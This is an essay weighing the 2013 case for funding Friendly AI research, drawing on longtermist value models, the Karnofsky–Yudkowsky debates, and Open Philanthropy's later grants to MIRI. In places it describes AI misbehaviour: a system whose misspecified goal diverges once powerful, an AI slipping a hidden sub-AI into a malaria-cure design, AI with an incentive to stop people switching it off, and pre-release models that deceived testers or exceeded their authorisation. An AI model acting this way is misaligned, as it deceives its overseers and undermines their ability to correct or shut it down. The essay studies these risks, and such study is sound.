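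Karnofsky thought a happy civilisation of any size might be worth only about three times as much as one of seven billion. Beckstead's argument could accommodate a modest discount on "extra" people, but this discount is larger. If Karnofsky was right, extinction would still be a terrible loss, but a donor couldn't multiply a tiny change in its probability by 10¹⁶ lives and expect the result to outweigh everything else. Step 1 would fail, or at least need a different defence.

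Yudkowsky asked about a chemical that causes painless heart attacks. Most people would want to remove it, and doing so would lengthen future lives, which also makes the painting larger. Karnofsky said he wasn't sure he would disagree with someone who didn't care about this, and that thought experiments so far from ordinary life rarely moved him. Yudkowsky suspected that using the galaxies to give existing people better lives might be worth more than creating new people. The future would then still be enormously valuable without a large population, and Karnofsky's view doesn't obviously rule this out.

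### How long the effects of a donation last

Suppose the future is as valuable as Beckstead thought. A donation can still fail to matter in the long run if later events wipe out its effects. The philosopher Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, built a model of this problem. (Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run.)

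Tarsney compared two uses of $1 million. Spent on public health, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, it slightly raises the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. He assumed, very cautiously, that humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if it spent all its working time over those 1,000 years on survival. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, which raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. The donation in the worked example above was 50 million times more effective than this.

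After the first 1,000 years, an event may come along that makes the donation irrelevant. Another catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the donation helped to save. Or, if humanity did die out, another intelligent species may take its place, so that the loss is no longer permanent. If such events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of avoiding them for *t* years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the donation is then

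p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

where *p* is the change in the chance of survival and V(t) is the extra value that a surviving civilisation produces in year *t*. In one version people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so V(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. In the other they never leave the solar system, and V(t) stays constant.

| Chance per year of a cancelling event | Value compared with public health, if people settle space | Value if they never do |
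|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 times | 0.00001 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 times | 0.0001 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 times | 0.001 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion times | 1.2 times |

With space settlement, the existential-risk donation is the better choice if cancelling events occur less often than about once every 7,400 years. Without it, they must occur less often than about once every 80 million years, which seems unlikely for a single planet. Tarsney chose pessimistic figures, though. With a more generous *p* of one in 10 billion, and 100 times as much value in the solar system each year, the donation is the better choice even if an event occurs about every 170 years.

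Nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, and this uncertainty favours the far future. Someone might be 99% sure that the chance of such an event is 1 in 100 each year, and give only a 1% probability to its being 1 in 100 million. In the space version, that 1% alone makes the donation worth about 4.5 billion times as much as one to public health. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For others, the case may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

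This strengthens step 1 for a donor who accepts Beckstead's Risk Neutrality, but makes it less secure for anyone uneasy about Pascal's mugging. In January 2014 all three men had agreed that multiplying big payoffs by small probabilities wasn't the best way to decide. The model also assumes that the donation helps. Tarsney notes that *p* could be negative, in which case the formula would magnify the harm just as much as it would have magnified the benefit.

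### Survival, or a better future

AI could make cancelling events much rarer. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors change their minds, but a superintelligence might keep the same goals for as long as it ran. Muehlhauser's comparison with a space probe depends on a similar assumption.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, developed the idea in *Beyond Existential Risk*. It argued that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in this century, largely because of advanced AI, and that people alive now can affect what gets locked in. Forethought was arguing against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That rule works well if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, because then all that matters is which group we end up in. Forethought thinks many futures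 fall in between, so a donor could do a great deal of good by moving the world from a mediocre future to a better one.

*Better Futures* uses a simple calculation to compare ensuring humanity's survival with improving the future it would have. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation will achieve on average 10% of the value it could have. The expected value is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times the first. The inputs are illustrative, and the larger gain may also be harder to achieve.

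Forethought's papers support Beckstead's view that trajectory changes matter, and they weaken the case for putting survival first. They also support step 2, provided "how machine intelligence develops" includes who controls the AI and what those people value. But a forecast of lock-in this century is a long-range claim about an unprecedented event, the kind Karnofsky trusted least.

### Is superintelligence coming?

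Muehlhauser thought superintelligence was probably inevitable. The evidence that AI can reach it has since become much stronger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and several hours by the end of the year, with a doubling time of months.

This strengthens the part of step 2 that says very capable AI is coming, and it counts against Karnofsky's old doubt that such AI would transform the world. But the tasks mostly involve software, and success at them can't show that a superintelligence would override every other influence on the future, or that its values would be impossible to correct later.

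Even if people can build superintelligence, they may choose not to. AI companies or governments could agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit.

That possibility weakens the claim that superintelligence is "inevitable", because an agreement could prevent it without a catastrophe, though the agreement would fail if a serious competitor stayed out. The rest of step 2 mostly holds, since a future in which people keep AI below some limit still depends heavily on how AI develops. The possibility also supports step 3, because negotiating a limit would be a way to influence AI without first solving Friendly AI.

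## Was Friendly AI research the right way to make AI go well?

Step 4 is meant to give donors who are already sure that the future depends on AI a reason to fund Friendly AI research in particular. Karnofsky had attacked this step in a 2012 essay, a year before Muehlhauser wrote it down. In it he made three technical objections, besides the complaints about how the institute was run. He thought the research would most likely have no effect, and that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would increase that risk.

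### Karnofsky's technical objections

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, checked by 100 of the world's best-qualified people. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. The argument might be wrong, or it might define safety wrongly. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appears only after the AI has changed a great deal. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one amounted to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

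He also accused the institute of ignoring a safer design, the "tool." A tool works out which action would best achieve some goal and displays the answer, while an "agent" also carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked like this and that very advanced AI could too. People could then use a powerful tool to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete. In his view, the institute was promoting the more dangerous option by laying the groundwork for agents.

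His last objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific, because the theory would matter only if AI jumped suddenly from specialised programs to general superintelligence. Specialised AI might first change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might make AI behave well in the course of making it competent, since they could judge the intelligence of an assistant like Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

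Some of these objections damage Muehlhauser's argument much more than others. In the worked example above, $1 million for Friendly AI research raised the chance of a good future by one in a million, which was worth 10 billion expected lives. If there is only a 10% chance that the research is relevant, that falls to 1 billion, which is still 5 million times better than bed nets but leaves the research further behind AI strategy. If the grant instead lowers the chance of a good future by one in a million, it destroys 10 billion expected lives, and the donor would have done better to buy bed nets or keep the money.

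The claim about tools matters most because it is the one that, if true, would make the research harmful. The prediction of disaster alone doesn't show that the research is harmful. If somebody is going to build a superintelligent agent anyway, a 10% chance of survival is better than none, and Karnofsky accepted that the prediction showed only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk by a limited amount.

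### The replies

Muehlhauser agreed in July 2012 that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and said the institute had spent years telling people so. On tools, he relied on a separate reply Yudkowsky had already written, which argued that a powerful tool has many hidden dangers and that making it safe would take the same kind of expert as making an agent safe. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so people will always have an incentive to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

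Karnofsky had anticipated this in his essay, arguing that a team reckless enough to release an agent to gain power wouldn't stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so such a team has to be dealt with through security measures. This seems right about a reckless team. It is less convincing about a team that wants to be careful but is wrong about what is safe, since that team might well use the theory if it existed.

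On irrelevance, Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of a Friendly AI team. Its members would become experts on "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value", rather than work blindly on a single theory, and part of their job would be to notice which research future developments were likely to make useless. He also denied that the case for such a team depended on a sudden jump. This reply makes the plan more likely to succeed, but it changes what the donor is funding. If the donor is funding a group of trained people, the donor needs to know whether proving theorems about self-modifying agents is the best way to train them.

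### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to argue about MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, and all five approved a list of their disagreements, which MIRI also published.

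Steinhardt thought statistical methods could make an AI robust, and that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees only when new cases come from the same source as the earlier ones. If you have drawn 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel, the next will probably be good too, but an AI that becomes superintelligent faces situations unlike its earlier ones. In his example, an AI that aims to produce smiles can do so only by making people happy during its first 10,000 trials, but it covers the world in smiley faces once it is powerful enough.

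Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. An AI needs a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and they thought a system with such a brittle idea of happiness would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could understand people perfectly. The programmers would have misunderstood the AI, because they had seen only its behaviour and had never known its goal. He thought errors in values were harder to catch than errors in beliefs, because "reality doesn't bite back" when an AI's values are wrong, whereas an AI that believes things fall upwards makes bad predictions and can correct itself.

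Muehlhauser's position was somewhere between the two. Engineers who send a robot to Mars test some parts statistically, prove things about others and add spare hardware. He expected AI to require all of these methods, plus a lot more work.

They also disagreed about whether safety has to be part of the design from the start. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to very capable AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which nobody would build if they began with safety. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could make such a system Friendly afterwards, so he had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to a project that was about to destroy the world. He thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the beginning. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research is done, the later in the process safety can be added.

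Karnofsky wanted to wait for better tools. He said that he and Yudkowsky might both think Friendly AI was nearly impossible, and that this was why people shouldn't attempt it with pure theory. He thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky answered that by the time such tools existed there might be no time left to use them, and that an AI clever enough to help might not be safe. Someone might ask it for a design to cure malaria and get one that worked but also contained a small new AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people would catch this by asking the AI to predict what would happen if they used the design. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to see what was going on inside an AI, a point Amodei called the linchpin of the debate.

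The debate over who could do the research was partly about Yudkowsky. Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it had to become an academic field like string theory. He thought academics lacked only the habit of choosing problems by their importance. Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things too. For example, he thought people who invented schemes for Friendly AI hardly ever tried to break them the way a computer security expert would. Amodei and Karnofsky pointed out that all his examples came from Friendly AI, which almost nobody had yet taken seriously enough to think about for long.

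MIRI's experience that year gave some support to each side. Its workshops drew 35 researchers, including 15 with PhDs and three with faculty posts, but MIRI said the workshops led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. He also found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. So academics could work on these problems, though he thought people made more progress when they had Friendly AI in mind.

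Yudkowsky made the most damaging admission for step 4 when Steinhardt asked about the Löbian obstacle, the problem about self-trust that MIRI had put at the front of its research. Yudkowsky said it might never come up in a real AI, and that he valued it because it was crisp enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what a person wants. Yudkowsky proposed another problem, how to build an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Both problems have a more obvious connection to safety than the Löbian obstacle.

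### Muehlhauser's reasons, and Wei Dai's doubts

Yudkowsky's reason for doing the research was that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser told the meeting that his own reasons were more varied. Besides those described earlier, he thought technical problems attracted more brilliant people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He was inviting workshop participants to a reading group he was starting on the draft of Bostrom's book. Academics were also more interested in technical work than in strategy. Most of these reasons could hold even if the theorems turned out to be useless, so his case is more robust than Yudkowsky's but defends step 4 less directly.

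Wei Dai, whose worries about faulty safety proofs Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, told Muehlhauser on LessWrong in 2013 that he thought Friendly AI problems and general AI problems were too closely connected for MIRI to publish work on one without helping the other. Researchers attracted by the mathematics might keep pursuing it for its own sake and end up making AI more capable. Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided this was a mistake. He also worried that an almost Friendly AI might be worse than an indifferent one, because a small error in a good set of values could lead it to cause enormous suffering. He wanted MIRI to recruit people for strategy research, where he saw no such danger.

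Muehlhauser granted the point about almost-Friendly AI, and doubted that MIRI's value lay in building Friendly AI itself. But he asked whether Dai would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort put into it to one with 40. Dai said that wasn't clear. Again, whether the research helps or harms matters more than how much it helps, and Muehlhauser answered that doing the research was the best way to learn more about which it does. That is a better reason for a small programme with frequent reviews than for trying to create a whole new field.

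### The funder changes its mind

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell on the Open Philanthropy Project. Nate Soares, a researcher who had first come to MIRI through its 2013 workshops, replaced him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from doubting the case for funding work on AI risk to advocating it.

Karnofsky had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had strong arguments against it, and his best guess at the argument was the difference between tools and agents. In the longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he writes that he moved to San Francisco, met people in the field, and found that most of them had not engaged with the question. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but it got a great deal of positive attention,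 and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher make his argument about tools. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make it very hard to see how a program reached its answers.

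This removes most of the support for his claim that MIRI was making things worse. But he hadn't given up on tools entirely, and he still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaw. He also still defended donors with little time who gave to GiveWell's top charities, and endorsed most of what he had said about this in the 2014 conversation.

He also remained unconvinced by MIRI's mathematics. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had asked reviewers to assess five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. According to a summary of the grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI (2016)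 called the grant its largest so far. Open Philanthropy (2017) then committed $3.75 million over three years, and in February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, seeing much the same pros and cons as before.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained the doubts about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. His best argument for this work was that people who don't fundamentally understand what they are building will make mistakes, and even small mistakes in a very advanced AI could be catastrophic. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write a more detailed argument and hadn't found one that persuaded them.

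Dewey could find no example of a complete theory of this kind being used to fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, and he thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He gave about a 10% chance that the research, once mature, would significantly help people build safe AI. Soares replied that basic theory, such as Turing's and Shannon's, had helped before, and that early design choices can be very hard to undo. For example, programmers still suffer from a decision the designers of the C language made in the early 1970s about how it stores text.

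A 10% chance of being useful is close to Karnofsky's 2012 estimate, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Karnofsky recommended withholding money, but in 2017 Dewey was "excited to support at least some" of the work, because the funder now thought AI risk was a priority and no longer thought MIRI was making it worse. Dewey also gave weight to the fact that hardly anyone else would pay for this research, but he was ambivalent about helping MIRI to expand it.

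Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, came to accept roughly the first three steps of Muehlhauser's argument as a guide to giving, but still doubted the fourth. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called the cause an outstanding opportunity and made it a larger "bet" than any of the funder's other areas that year. The doubts about MIRI's route weren't wholly independent of the 2013 argument, because Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists Steinhardt and Amodei as science advisers to the project. (Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and AI risk remains one of its main causes.) Muehlhauser himself later led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, which is closer to the alternatives he listed in 2013 than to the mathematics he recommended.

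MIRI also changed its strategy, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and seek an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. In 2013 it had done the reverse, cutting back on outreach to concentrate on mathematics. MIRI therefore no longer acts on step 4, though this doesn't prove that the mathematics was a bad bet in 2013, since Yudkowsky had warned then that time might run out.

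### How developers shape AI's values now

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly shape a system's values by training rather than by writing down a goal and proving that the system will keep it. "Claude's new constitution" (Anthropic, January 2026) describes a document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The document mainly explains in ordinary language why the model should act in certain ways, and sets firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, the model should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because its values may be flawed. Amodei, who argued with Yudkowsky about these questions in 2013, is now Anthropic's chief executive.

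This bears out Steinhardt and Amodei's view on method. Steinhardt had predicted that developers would want better ways to give AI complicated goals well before it was superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on this. Steinhardt couldn't name anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected that still to be true in 30 years. Such work became central to the AI business much sooner. Yudkowsky had also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction, and thought a question-answering system without goals would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Chatbots that answer questions on almost anything arrived within a decade, though it's debatable whether they count as free of goals.

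Karnofsky's view of tool AI held up less well. Developers soon gave their chatbots the ability to act, and they now sell agents that carry out long tasks. Muehlhauser had said that incentives would lead them to do this. He was also right that the quickest route to capable AI would be machine learning, not designs that put safety first. By prioritizing oversight, Anthropic is trying to train the kind of agent Yudkowsky asked for in 2013, a capable one that lets people switch it off.

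Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that developers want. In some tests before release, models have deceived people or gone beyond what they were authorised to do. This counts against Karnofsky's suggestion that good behaviour might come along with competence, and supports MIRI's view that a very capable system can still have the wrong aims. But it also fits Karnofsky's hope that developers would be able to test their AI and find its faults early. Yudkowsky had said he would be much more optimistic if AI went wrong in small steps that grew gradually, and a failed test before release is a very small step. He doubted that the worst problems would show up this way, and tests on today's models can't settle whether he was right.
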